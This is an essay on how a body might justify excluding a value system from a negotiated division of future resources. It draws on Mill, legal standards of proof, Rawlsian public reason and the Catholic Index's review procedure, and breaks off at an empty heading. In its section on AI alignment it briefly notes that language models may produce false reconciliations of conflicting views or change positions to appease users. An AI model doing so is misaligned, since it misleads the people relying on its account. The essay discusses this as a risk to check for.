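# Public reasons, adversarial challenge and proof in decisions to exclude a value system

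## Why exclusion decisions need reasons, challenge and proof

Some plans for the long-term future would divide resources among groups with conflicting moral views, so that each group can build what it values on its own part. Some of these plans make an exception for a few views deemed so bad that they should get nothing. Applying that exception requires an exclusion, which is a decision that a value system, or the people who hold it, gets no share or no say in an arrangement open to others. A value system here is a set of moral, religious or political commitments that guides what its holders would do with resources and power. The excluding body is the person or institution that decides. No court or treaty has rules for excluding value systems in this way, so the nearest evidence comes from institutions that have banned books, parties and organisations.

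The case for dividing the future rests on moral trade, an exchange that leaves each party with an outcome it judges morally better. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a small example. Annie cares most that people recycle, and Bob cares most that they don't litter. Bob starts recycling in return for Annie giving up littering, and both think the world is better for it. The essay also applies the idea to dividing up space. Most people want a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants the greatest possible total wellbeing. The majority takes the Milky Way, the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach, and both groups get nearly everything they wanted.

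The third party in this example is a religious community that believes hardship gives life its worth. It would settle its galaxies with people who face illness and bereavement that technology could have prevented. All three parties have already agreed to give nothing to any view that would deliberately create suffering on a large scale, and the utilitarians claim that the community's view would do this. The community replies that it wants courage and devotion, which require hardship, and that anyone could leave. The utilitarians may be right, but so far they have only made an accusation, and they would receive half of whatever the community loses.

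A mistaken exclusion could last because of lock-in, a state in which particular values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI could make contracts iron-clad, which would help parties trade even if they do not trust each other. But an iron-clad contract that wrongly excluded a community would also keep that community excluded.

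The parties want to keep out what is "intolerable", but that word is ambiguous. Heyd (1996), in *Toleration*, treats toleration as restraint, on moral grounds, toward a belief or action that one disapproves of. It therefore differs from indifference and from a truce that one side accepts out of fear. The intolerable is what lies beyond this restraint. Because the word can refer to either beliefs or actions, an excluding body can shift from one to the other without noticing.

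A rule against conduct forbids everyone from using resources in a particular way, such as to create people who cannot leave a life of pain. Under such a rule, the religious community would keep its galaxies for every other purpose. Excluding the belief takes away the holders' whole share, whatever they would have done with it, and requires predicting that they would act on the belief and not change their minds. Conduct rules also have dangers. Forethought warns that a majority could ban things that it cares little about but a minority values highly. Still, where a conduct rule would reliably prevent the harm, excluding the belief as well takes away the holders' share without adding any protection.

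### Mill on infallibility

John Stuart Mill gives the classic argument for hearing a condemned opinion in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). The opinion that an authority wants to suppress may be true. The authority denies this, but it is fallible, and if it refuses a hearing because it feels sure, it treats its own certainty as absolute certainty. Mill concludes that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility".

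Mill argues that fallible people are entitled to act on an opinion with confidence only if others are free to contest it. He considers the objection that banning a pernicious doctrine should need no more certainty than going to war. Governments have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, yet nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight, and if the chance of error forbade action, people would leave all their duties undone. Mill replies that presuming an opinion true because nobody has refuted it, despite every opportunity to do so, is different from assuming it true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. He notes that even the Catholic Church hears a "devil's advocate" before it declares anyone a saint.

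This reply leaves room for exclusion. Mill allows fallible people to act on their judgment, provided that others could challenge it beforehand and can go on challenging it afterwards. His argument also applies only in part, because a community excluded from a galaxy could still preach its views. It applies more fully the longer the exclusion lasts, since a view whose supporters have no resources and no seat in decision-making may eventually have nobody left to argue for it.

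Mill also answered a defence the utilitarians might offer, that they call the community's faith dangerous without calling it false. He argued that whether an opinion is harmful is itself a matter of opinion, as open to dispute as its truth, so a judge of harm needs the same infallibility as a judge of truth unless people are free to defend the opinion. He thought charges of immorality were the most perilous. Athens convicted Socrates of impiety and of corrupting the young, and Mill believed that the tribunal honestly thought him guilty. Forethought gives a modern reason for the same worry. If a correct moral view exists, it would probably strike most people as weird and even alien, and it could look intolerable to them for that reason alone.

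However, Mill selected his examples. The condemnation of Socrates shows that sincere judges can make a terrible mistake, but not how often they do. Many condemned doctrines still seem to have deserved it.

### Standards of proof

Once the excluding body has heard the other side, it needs a rule for how sure it must be before it excludes a value system. Courts use a standard of proof, which sets how strong the evidence must be before they may decide against someone. This differs from the burden of proof, which determines which side loses if the evidence falls short. The following standards run from weakest to strongest, with American uses as examples.

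| Standard | What the evidence must show | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that point to wrongdoing, without making it likely | A brief police stop |
| Reasonable grounds to believe (in American law, probable cause) | Facts that would lead a sensible person to believe the allegation | An arrest or a search |
| Preponderance of the evidence, or balance of probabilities | The allegation is more likely true than false | A civil suit over money |
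| Clear and convincing evidence | The allegation is highly probable | Deportation, or commitment to a mental hospital |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remains | A criminal conviction |

The choice of a standard of proof can decide a case, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970) shows. A New York judge found that a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge conceded that the proof might not establish guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, but state law required only a preponderance of the evidence, and the boy faced up to six years in a training school. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Harlan, concurring, wrote that the choice of standard reflects the "comparative social costs" of mistakes. He also quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore's remark that nobody has yet found a way to measure the intensity of belief. Any number attached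 to a standard is therefore an aid to reasoning rather than a measurement.

A criminal trial is an imperfect model for exclusion, because it determines whether somebody did something. The U.S. Supreme Court decided a closer case in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), where a mother had asked the state to commit her son to a mental hospital indefinitely. Frank Addington conceded that he was ill and did not contest the evidence of threats and assaults, but he disputed that he was probably dangerous. The Court required clear and convincing evidence. It considered a preponderance of the evidence too weak, since a person who may lose his liberty should not share the risk of error equally with the state. It considered proof beyond reasonable doubt too demanding, since psychiatrists might never be able to meet that standard for dangerousness.

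The charge against the religious community is also a prediction, based on scripture and past behaviour, about what its members would do in conditions nobody has seen. If the parties demand that this be proved beyond reasonable doubt, they will probably never exclude anyone. People who would welcome that result should argue for dropping the exception instead of keeping one that can never apply.

### Where the threshold comes from

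Harlan's remark about the harm from errors can be stated exactly. Let p be the probability that a value system meets the agreed criterion for exclusion. Let a be the harm from wrongful exclusion (excluding a value system that does not meet the criterion) and b the harm from wrongful admission (admitting one that does). Assume for now that correct decisions cause no harm.

Excluding is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)a. Admitting is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pb. Exclusion is the better choice when

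(1 − p)a < pb, which rearranges to p > a/(a + b).

If wrongful exclusion is nine times as bad as wrongful admission, then a = 9b and the threshold is 9b/10b, or 0.9. The law professor John Kaplan proposed a rule of this kind for criminal trials in 1968. Under his rule, as Koppl (2018) describes it, a court should convict only if the expected harms of acquittal exceed the expected benefits. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) derives the same formula from a theory of just punishment. If a false conviction is s times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is s/(s + 1), so a ratio of ten gives 10/11, or about 0.91.

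The threshold also depends on the value of correct decisions, as critics of Kaplan soon objected. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, works through one of their examples, which scores a true conviction at 1, a true acquittal at 0, a false acquittal at −1 and a false conviction at −10. Counting the correct decisions lowers the threshold from 91% to 83%. The formula still works if a and b are differences between outcomes: a is how much worse it is to exclude an acceptable view than to admit it (here 10), and b is how much worse it is to admit an unacceptable view than to exclude it (here 2). The threshold is then 10/(10 + 2), or about 83%.

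The threshold depends only on the ratio of a to b, and permanence raises a. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), New York had ended a couple's rights in three of their children on a preponderance of the evidence. The termination was final, and the Court required at least clear and convincing evidence. By contrast, the Court in *Addington* had accepted less than the criminal standard for committing people to hospital, partly because doctors and family would have continuous chances to correct a wrongful commitment. If a is 9b, the threshold is 0.9. It rises to 0.99 if permanence raises a to 99b, and falls to about 0.82 if regular review instead halves a to 4.5b.

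There is another reason to set a high standard of proof for exclusion. Forethought thinks the most likely route to a very good future is bargaining by people who hold the correct moral view, who might be as few as one in a million. A wrongful exclusion could remove those people from the bargaining.

On the other hand, b grows with the harm a party could do with its share. A group might threaten to create what its rivals most hate unless they meet its demands, and then carry out the threat. Forethought argues that, on moral views that give bad outcomes more weight than good ones, most of the future's value could disappear even if such threats consume only a small fraction of resources. If b is nine times a, the threshold is 0.1, and the excluding body should exclude a view that is nine times as likely to be acceptable as not.

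That is hard to accept. Jellema meets the same problem with an imaginary law that detains repeat violent offenders for up to two years. If failing to detain a dangerous person is ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one, the law could detain people who have only about a 10% probability of being dangerous. Jellema finds this threshold far too low, revises how bad each error is taken to be, and arrives at about 50%. The revision had a reason, since the ten-to-one ratio came from comparing three days in hospital with a killing, which fits two years' detention badly. Still, one could complain that Jellema chose the answer first. If a body that excludes value systems publishes how bad it considers each kind of error, others can find mistakes like the one in the original ratio.

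Günther argues that a court should ignore the social benefit of locking up dangerous people and count only justice to the defendant, so the threshold of proof never falls below one half. The same limit makes sense for exclusion if excluding a view condemns it as wicked, but if exclusion only prevents harm, the size of the harm has to count.

Part of the difficulty goes away if the excluding body measures b as the cost of admitting a view under the best available safeguards, such as conduct rules and monitoring, which may contain most of the danger. But a share, once granted, may be as hard to take back as an exclusion is to undo. Lock-in therefore raises both a and b, and it raises the threshold only when it raises a by a larger factor than b.

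People also disagree widely about the ratio. Jellema reports a survey by Nicholas Scurich and Richard John about physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone when necessary. The median doctor thought one such failure was as bad as seven needless restraints. The formula gives a threshold of 0.993 for the patients' answer and 0.125 for the doctors'. The utilitarians and the religious community would probably be at least as far apart. They would do better to agree on a ratio before anyone makes an accusation.

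### When few views meet the criterion

A threshold of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten exclusions will be right. Jellema notes that in criminal trials, the mix of errors also depends on how many defendants are actually guilty and how well the court weighs the evidence.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 value systems seek a share and 5 of them meet the criterion for exclusion. The excluding body correctly flags 90% of those 5 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 95. If it excludes every system it flags, it will on average exclude 4.5 rightly and 9.5 wrongly. About two exclusions in three are mistakes, even though the body judges each kind of system correctly nine times in ten. If it wrongly flagged only 2% of the acceptable systems, wrongful exclusions would fall to 1.9, still about 30% of the total. For nine exclusions in ten to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one acceptable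 system in 190.

These results depend heavily on the base rate, the proportion of views that really meet the criterion. If 50 of the 100 did, the original process would exclude 45 rightly and 5 wrongly. Nobody knows the base rate for value systems, but it is probably low, because parties to a negotiation are unlikely to accept a criterion that many of them expect to meet.

The same figures can illustrate the value of a challenge. An opponent who cleared four out of five wrongly flagged views, and none of the rightly flagged ones, would cut the mistakes from 9.5 to 1.9. Real opponents will also clear some rightly flagged views, which b accounts for.

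### Five questions for every case

Formal provisions for reasons, challenge and proof can each be useless in practice. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) classifies these failures into five types for people who try to contest decisions made by algorithms, such as a refused loan. A failure at any stage blocks the challenge. Adapting this classification to exclusion decisions gives five questions.

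1. Are reasons given? Stewart's example of failure is a rejected application with no explanation. The religious community needs to know which part of the criterion it supposedly meets, and on what facts.
2. Can the evidence be tested? A loan applicant who hears "insufficient credit history" cannot check the assessment or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. The community would need to see the passages and forecasts that the utilitarians rely on, and whether anyone has applied the same reading to other creeds.
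3. Is there a forum? A website may tell a user when it removed a post and offer no appeal. For exclusion, somebody must have the job of hearing the answer, and a forum that the accuser controls hardly counts.
4. Does the forum have a standard? Stewart has in mind appeals in which reviewers have unlimited discretion and nobody knows what would count as winning. An excluding body needs a published criterion and a standard of proof, since a clear definition of "intolerable" helps little if mere suspicion can satisfy it.
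5. Does winning change anything? A credit bureau may admit an error and leave the record as it was. The community may win its case after the other parties have settled its galaxies, so the remedy has to include holding the disputed share in reserve until the challenge is over.

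## Public reason: which grounds may justify an exclusion

An excluding body could publish its reasons, hear an opponent, apply a high standard of proof, and still exclude the religious community on the ground that its creed is false. The parties therefore also need a rule about which grounds can justify an exclusion. The most developed proposal is public reason, the requirement that people justify political power on grounds that citizens with different reasonable views could accept.

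The American philosopher John Rawls set out this idea in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In a letter printed in the book's expanded edition (2005), he called a later essay, *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), by far the best statement of his views. Rawls was writing about citizens of a constitutional democracy, who live under the same laws from birth to death. Parties who plan to settle separate galaxies have less in common, so his idea needs some adapting to fit them.

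### Rawls's test

Rawls starts from reasonable pluralism. People who are free to think and argue arrive at conflicting religious, moral and philosophical outlooks, which he calls comprehensive doctrines, and this can happen without anyone reasoning badly. He attributes it to the "burdens of judgment". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* lists these burdens as evidence that is often complex and conflicting, vague concepts, and the effect of life experience on how people weigh values. The dispute about hardship looks like a disagreement of this kind. Someone who nursed a dying parent may weigh courage against pain differently from someone who never had to, and it is hard to think of a fact that would settle the matter.

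If such disagreement is permanent, nobody can justify power over everyone else by citing their own doctrine. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) summarises Rawls's principle of legitimacy as the view that power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Similarly, Rawls argues in the 1997 essay that people exercise political power properly only if they sincerely think their reasons are sufficient and reasonably think that other citizens might reasonably accept them. Those citizens must be able to accept the reasons as free and equal people, not because they are dominated, manipulated or pressured by their weak position.

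Rawls derives a duty of civility from this. On constitutional essentials and basic justice, which includes the distribution of wealth, officials and candidates should explain their positions in terms that others could accept, and voters should hold them to this. He made the duty moral because a legal one would conflict with freedom of speech. An excluding body could go further and adopt a binding rule about what it may cite in its own decisions, since such a rule would not stop anyone from speaking. The utilitarians could still say anything about the community among themselves, just as Rawls exempts churches, universities and the press from the duty.

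Rawls's proviso still lets people argue from their comprehensive doctrines, including religious ones, in political debate at any time, provided that in due course they also give political reasons sufficient for the same conclusion. The abolitionists argued from religion, but basic constitutional values also supported their demands. Rawls left open who must give the political reasons and when. If an exclusion may be permanent, the excluding body should give them itself, in its statement of reasons, before the decision takes effect.

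Rawls holds secular philosophies to the same standard as religions, and total utilitarianism is also a comprehensive doctrine. If the utilitarians object only that the community's galaxies would contain less wellbeing than they could, their objection is no more admissible than a charge of sin, because it depends on everyone else accepting utilitarianism.

Rawls wrote little about what to do with doctrines that reject this arrangement. Pennanen's *Political Liberalism and the Preventive Containment of Unreasonable Beliefs and Behavior* collects the few passages. In one, Rawls wrote that society has to contain such doctrines "like war and disease", but he never defined containment. In his milder 1997 essay, he applies the same principles of toleration to reasonable and unreasonable doctrines and asks what conduct those principles permit. He would restrict political speech only in a constitutional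 emergency. (Militant democracies such as Germany, whose constitutional court can ban a party over its aims, may act sooner.) So Rawls is willing to call a doctrine unreasonable, but he does not treat that alone as a reason to take anything away from the people who hold it.

### Shared reasons or separate ones

Philosophers who accept public reason disagree about whether everyone must be able to accept the same reasons. On the consensus version, which Rawls seems to have held, the grounds for a rule must be considerations that everyone recognises as valid, though people may weigh them differently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Albert supports a rule because it promotes equality of opportunity, Betty supports it because it protects religious freedom, and each accepts that the other's reason is valid. Gerald Gaus and other defenders of the convergence version require only that each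 person have a sufficient reason of their own, so Albert and Betty could support the rule for reasons from different religions.

Convergence admits more kinds of reasons, but it also requires that everyone subject to a rule, including the people it targets, have sufficient reason to accept it. Suppose the parties propose to ban the religious community from the division altogether. The majority finds the community's way of life cruel, the utilitarians find it wasteful, and a rival church finds it blasphemous. Each accuser has a reason to support the ban, but the community has no reason to accept it, so convergence does not justify the ban.

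On the consensus version, the grounds for a ban must be reasons of a kind the community could accept, even if it rejects them. "Wasteful" and "blasphemous" fail this test. "Cruel" might pass if the accusers can restate it as harm to particular people, and the ban could then go ahead over the community's objection. Rawls accepts this sort of outcome in the dispute over abortion. If people vote sincerely on political reasons, he thinks the resulting law is legitimate and binds those who lost, though it may be mistaken and they may keep arguing against it. Consensus therefore allows an excluding body fewer kinds of reasons than convergence does, but lets it exclude more communities.

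For Gaus, an objection can block a rule only if people would be justified in holding it after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning from their own commitments. If the community rejected a rule only because it had misread its own scripture, its objection would not count.

Rawls opposed justifying a rule to one group after another until everyone is covered, because that gives a society no shared basis for its decisions. Private reasons for an exclusion are also hard to challenge in practice. An opponent can dispute whether a way of life injures people, but to answer a charge of blasphemy they would have to argue theology with the church that made it. Defenders of convergence reply that the consensus version demands too much of people who reason differently. They have a point here, because Rawls could draw shared reasons from the public culture of a constitutional democracy, whereas parties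 dividing up space may share little beyond the terms they have signed.

### Three grounds for exclusion

The two versions can be compared on three accusations that an excluding body is likely to hear.

| Ground for exclusion | Consensus | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| "It is heresy" | Fails | Fails |
| "It would create suffering in beings who cannot consent" | Passes where the beings are people; unclear otherwise | Passes unless a party values the suffering itself |
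| "Its holders would use their share to threaten others" | Passes if evidence open to everyone supports it | A general rule against threats probably passes |

Rawls treats heresy as an easy case, because anyone who would deny people religious liberty must give them reasons they could accept as well as understand. Michael Servetus, whom Geneva burned for heresy in 1553, could understand why John Calvin wanted him dead, but he could not reasonably be expected to accept Calvin's reasons. Convergence gives the same result, because a sincere dissenter has no reason of their own to accept punishment for dissent.

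Accusers can get around this by restating the charge in political terms. In 1784 and 1785, Patrick Henry argued for establishing the Anglican Church in Virginia on the ground that Christian knowledge improves morals and keeps the peace. James Madison answered him on the same terms, and among other evidence he could point to Pennsylvania, which had prospered without an established church. A persecutor could likewise claim that heresy causes disorder. The persecutor would still have to prove this claim, but it is admissible on the consensus version, and probably should be, because an opponent can test it as Madison tested Henry's.

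The charge about suffering is too broad, because nobody consents to being born and every parent creates someone who will suffer. To single out anyone, the accusers would have to narrow the charge to severe suffering that its victims cannot escape. The investigation would then have to establish whether anyone could leave, as the community says. The narrower charge appeals to protecting people from serious harm, a value about as widely shared as any. Children are covered too, since Rawls counts their equality as future citizens among the political values.

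Public reason is harder to apply to beings who are not citizens. Rawls's citizens have two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good. Most animals lack these powers, and nobody knows which digital minds would have them. *Artificial Persons* (2026) examines how Rawls's political conception of the person applies to AI systems. Reasonable people disagree about how much the suffering of such beings matters, and they usually argue from comprehensive doctrines, so they may not have enough shared reasons to settle the question. Rawls would resolve a stand-off by a vote, which does little for beings who cannot vote. The parties would do better to state in their original agreement whose suffering the ban covers.

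On the convergence version, the religious community could accept such a ban for its own reasons, since courage does not require torment without escape. A party that prized suffering for its own sake could not accept it, but most theorists would disregard that party, just as they do not require a ban on murder to be acceptable to murderers. Gaus also argues that many possible rules are better for everyone than anarchy. This argument may work for murder, since a murderer can also be a victim, but it is less convincing here because a party that creates helpless beings has nothing to fear from them.

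The charge that a party plans to make threats is the easiest to state in shared terms. Peace and security are political values on any list, and someone who intends to extort resources is not offering fair terms. But the charge is hard to support with the kind of evidence Rawls allows. He wants citizens to rely on widely accepted truths and uncontroversial science, not on elaborate, disputed economic theories. A forecast of what a religious community would do with a galaxy centuries from now would almost certainly rest on a disputed theory. The charge is much stronger against a party that has already made threats.

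Convergence supports a general rule against threats, because any party that might become a victim has its own reason to want the rule. A party that expects always to be the strongest may have no such reason. Once a party is accused, it has a new reason to resist the rule, so the parties should adopt it before anyone is accused.

### Who counts as reasonable?

These results depend on whose acceptance matters. Rawls counts only reasonable people, who propose fair terms, keep to them if others do, and accept the burdens of judgment. Some limit of this kind is hard to avoid, because without one a single racist could block a law against discrimination. But an excluding body could use the limit to assume its own conclusion. It could declare that anyone who tolerates preventable illness fails to treat people as equals. It could then dismiss the community's objections as unreasonable and conclude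 that the exclusion is acceptable to every reasonable party, without any evidence about what the community would do.

The danger is real because the category of unreasonable doctrines is wide. Rawls's examples include many fundamentalist religions, the divine right of monarchs, and dictatorship. Pennanen reports Martha Nussbaum's objection that Rawls's standards would also disqualify many doctrines held by respectful citizens, including major religions. Kelly and McPherson (2001), in *On tolerating the unreasonable*, propose a narrower test. They would tolerate politically reasonable people and include them in the social contract, even if their moral or philosophical views are unreasonable. This test seems better suited to dividing the future, where the parties care more about whether the community will keep an agreement than about how well it argues.

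Jonathan Quong gives the fullest account of what happens to people who fail the test. In *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011), as Pennanen describes it, Quong counts citizens as unreasonable if they reject any of three ideas: that society should be a fair system of cooperation, that citizens are free and equal, and that reasonable pluralism is a fact. He also counts them as unreasonable if they accept these ideas but give them too little priority. Unreasonable views have no part in deciding what rights everyone has, but the people who hold them keep the ordinary rights and benefits of citizenship. If the parties followed Quong here, they could exclude a value system from their decisions and still give its holders their share.

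An example from Matt Sleat, which Pennanen also discusses, illustrates the difference. People deciding how to cut a cake fairly can disregard a guest who wants all of it. Sleat objects that this does not explain why they may force the guest to accept the result. The greedy guest also still gets a slice under a fair division.

Quong then limits this protection, because he holds that nobody has a right to be unreasonable. In an interview with 3:16 AM, *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, he says that neo-Nazis have no protected right to march in support of the claim that other citizens lack equal standing, just as people have no right to steal. He would also let the state contain unreasonable views before they become an emergency, though restricting basic rights would require extremely compelling public reasons. He worries less about reclusive groups such as the Amish than about politically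 active ones. But he thinks illiberal schooling can justify intervention even where the threat to stability is low, because it may damage children's capacity for justice. By these criteria, the religious community's isolation would count in its favour, though the way it raised its children might count against it.

Steiner, in *Unreasonableness and Rights*, argues against Quong that conduct may be prohibited when it violates somebody's rights, and that its unreasonableness adds nothing to the case for prohibiting it. This seems right, at least for exclusion. Theft is wrong because it takes what belongs to another person, whatever the thief believes about property. If the excluding body has to name the right at stake and explain how the community would violate it, an opponent can test that explanation. Steiner's approach does require a prior account of what each person is owed, and the parties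 may disagree about that too, but they would at least be arguing about the right question.

The safest course is therefore for an excluding body to use public reason only to reject grounds such as heresy. It should never exclude a value system just for being "unreasonable".

Rawls would probably find this too lenient. He wanted citizens to support a constitution for moral reasons, and he distrusted a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it cannot win. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century had such a truce, and either side would have imposed its faith if it had become strong enough. But parties to a moral trade may not need the moral commitment Rawls wanted if their contracts are iron-clad. *The place of unreasonable people beyond Rawls* (Sala 2013) defends a stable *modus vivendi* as a realistic way to include people who do not share the right reasons for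 agreement. If the contracts might fail, Rawls's worry applies, and a party's hope of eventual domination becomes evidence that it may threaten others.

### Does public reason fail its own test?

Critics also doubt that the idea is coherent. Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, saw no stable position between actual agreement and plain rational justification. Bigots can veto decent laws if theorists idealise people only slightly, but under heavy idealisation "what reasonable people would accept" comes to mean "what is right", and acceptance adds nothing to the justification. David Enoch adds that heavy idealisation may leave out almost all real people.

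Some defenders reply by looking for a moderate degree of idealisation, and others deny that public reason was ever meant to imitate consent. An excluding body can at least avoid the worst of the problem by being honest. It should not tell a community that the community has in some sense accepted its own exclusion when it means that a wiser community would have done so.

Steven Wall, like Raz and Enoch, argues that public reason defeats itself. Public reason implies that a rule lacks authority unless it can be justified to everyone it applies to. But the principle of public reason seems to need the same justification, and many people reject it, including those who think politics should follow God's law. If it cannot be justified to them, it seems to lack authority by its own standard.

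One reply is that the principle needs no such justification because it only restrains coercion and does not coerce anyone. This seems promising for exclusion, since restricting the permissible grounds can only prevent exclusions, but admitting a party can also do harm. If the restriction rules out the only available argument against a dangerous party, that party's future victims can reasonably ask why they should accept it.

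David Estlund concedes that the principle of public reason applies to itself. He points out that it could pass its own test too easily if its defenders counted only people who already accept it, just as a principle giving Albert exclusive moral authority would pass if only Albert's opinion counted. On Estlund's view, defenders have to claim that public reason is true, even though they usually avoid claims about moral truth. An excluding body that took this position would have to admit to the community that its procedure rests on a moral claim the community may reject. The body would then find it harder to explain why only its own side may appeal to a contested truth.

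Quong replies by addressing only people who already hold some abstract liberal values, such as fair cooperation among free and equal citizens, and tries to show what follows for them. He grounds public reason in justice, which people with very different beliefs can value. Wall had already pointed out that arguments of this kind face a difficulty, because an ideal rich enough to imply public reason will be controversial, while one that everyone can share may be too thin to imply it. Quong's position is consistent, but it gives people who never held those liberal values little reason to accept public reason.

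The parties could agree to make heresy inadmissible as a ground for exclusion without proving that public reason is the correct theory of legitimacy. Each might agree because it fears that others will one day call it heretical. This is a convergence argument for a rule about shared reasons, so the parties need no common philosophy. It will not persuade a party that is sure of staying in the majority. It also does not help anyone left out of the negotiation, because someone has already decided who may set the rules.

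### Public reason in AI alignment

Researchers who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on suitable goals and values, face a version of this dispute. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues for aligning AI with principles that people could support for different reasons, rather than trying to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even someone who had found that theory could not expect to persuade everyone else, so powerful AI built on it would impose one group's values on others. Gabriel considers human rights a promising candidate for principles with broad support. He also thinks that AI may need constraints against practices that are oppressive or harmful to human life, even where a society widely supports them.

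Gabriel is cautious about apparent agreement. He cites a review by Anna Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found convergence on five principles, including non-maleficence, but substantial disagreement about what those principles mean. The word "harm" could cause the same problem in an exclusion. The utilitarians and the religious community might both agree to ban harm, even though the utilitarians mean preventable illness and the community means a life that never calls for courage.

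Gabriel also suggests, following Rawls, asking what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Real negotiators cannot forget their own faith, but agreeing on how bad each kind of error is before anyone makes an accusation would have some of the same effect. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) extends the argument to AI, holding that systems that shape a society's basic institutions must meet a standard of public justification.

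More recent work examines who should choose the values. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), consider three methods: crowdsourcing moral judgments, training models on human feedback, and giving them a written constitution. They conclude that none of these makes a model's answers to controversial moral questions politically legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum, in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), respond that these methods put values into a model but leave open who picked them. In their view, uncertainty about morality leaves a "justificatory gap". People could cite the right answer if they knew it. Because they don't, supporters of democratic alignment hope that giving everyone affected a say will justify the result. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this is enough, and suggest combining public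 participation with expert judgment and institutional safeguards. Voting is especially unlikely to fill the gap when the decision is whether to exclude a community's values, because that community can expect to lose the vote.

Two papers warn against superficial agreement. *Justice After Identity* (2026) calls for a procedure that can tell legitimate pluralism from preventable harm, and cautions that language models may write polished reconciliations of views that still conflict. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) draws on the later Rawls to argue that value conflicts should stay visible, and that users should be able to tell whether a system changed its position for a reason or to appease them. An excluding body that had an AI system draft its statement of reasons would need to check the draft for false reconciliations and for positions changed to appease. The statement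 should present the community's objections in the community's own terms, including any that the body cannot answer.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses "legitimacy" in a different, sociological sense, in which a power is legitimate if the public recognises it as justified. This is worth measuring, since people may resist AI systems whose authority they do not recognise. But legitimacy in this sense does not protect an unpopular minority, because even the burning of Servetus would count as legitimate if the citizens of Geneva approved of it.

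## The Catholic Index: how Rome examined books before condemning them

For four centuries, the Catholic Church condemned books mainly for heresy. Its Index of Forbidden Books, which had legal force until 1966, listed works that Catholics could not read or own without permission. The Church judged what a book taught, whatever its author or readers had done. Public reason rules out heresy as a ground for exclusion, so parties of different faiths who want to divide the future cannot use the Church's criterion. They can learn more from its procedure, which was a serious attempt to examine a doctrine before condemning it.

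### Two offices and a list

Pope Paul III set up the Roman Inquisition in 1542, under six cardinals, to stop Protestant teaching from spreading in Italy. In 1559 it issued the first Roman list titled "Index". According to Catholic Answers' *Censorship of Books*, this list banned everything certain heretics had written or would write, as well as future books from printers who had published heresy. The milder Index that replaced it in 1564, after the Council of Trent, still banned every book by the founders of Protestant movements, including those unrelated to religion. These bans applied to authors rather than ideas, so a book's contents could not change the result.

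Printers soon produced more books than the Inquisition could read, so in 1571 Pius V created the Congregation of the Index, a committee of cardinals that dealt only with books. The Inquisition could still judge books, and popes never settled the overlap in their authority, according to *To Promote and Safeguard the Faith* (2015), a history of these offices by the Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith. In practice the Congregation of the Index handled most cases. The Jesuit magazine America, which interviewed the church historian Hubert Wolf in 2005 about his research in the archives, put the Inquisition's share at 2 or 3 percent, usually theology books.

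Benedict XIV reformed the system on 9 July 1753 with *Sollicita ac provida*, a constitution (a kind of papal law). He had judged books for both offices and had also been Promoter of the Faith, the official who argues against proposed saints. *La nouvelle législation de l'Index* (1899), by the canon lawyer Boudinhon, reprints the constitution in Latin and French. In the constitution, Benedict mentions complaints that Rome condemned books, especially books by Catholics, rashly and carelessly, and that it condemned authors without hearing them. He answered the first complaint with detailed rules and the second mostly by defending Rome's practice.

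### From denunciation to ban

Under Benedict's rules, a case before the Congregation of the Index went through six steps.

1. Someone denounced a book to the Congregation's secretary. He asked why it deserved a ban, then read it with two consultors (the cardinals' expert advisers) to see whether the charge had any substance.
2. If it did, a reader who knew the subject wrote an opinion, giving the page of every passage he objected to.
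3. The pope's theologian and six consultors met to check this opinion against the book. The secretary picked the consultors to suit the subject and recorded their views.
4. If the author was a Catholic and the first reader wanted a ban, a second reader examined the book, even if the consultors already agreed with the first. He saw the first opinion but not its writer's name. If he thought the book should go free, a third reader received both opinions, again without names.
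5. The cardinals decided whether to ban the book, require corrections or let it go.
6. The secretary gave the pope a full report, and no ban took effect without the pope's approval.

The Inquisition followed much the same course. Benedict wrote the fourth step for its cases and extended it to the Index.

If the first reader wanted to clear a book, no second reader was needed. The procedure therefore had a stronger safeguard against wrongful bans than against wrongful clearances, which makes sense for any excluding body that considers wrongful exclusion the worse mistake. Benedict hid the first reader's name so that the second could speak freely. But the second reader still began with a list of alleged errors and might have judged the book differently without it. An excluding body could have both readers write their opinions before either sees the other's.

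Benedict dropped these precautions for books in which a heretic deliberately defended errors against Catholic dogma, and for books that encouraged vice. Rome could ban such a book as soon as a reader found the error. This saved time, since the Church had already condemned Lutheranism and did not need to reconsider it for every Lutheran book. But it gave the least protection to the authors whom Roman readers were most likely to misunderstand. The religious community that wants to keep hardship in its galaxies would be in the heretic's position, because none of its judges share its faith.

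### Rules for readers

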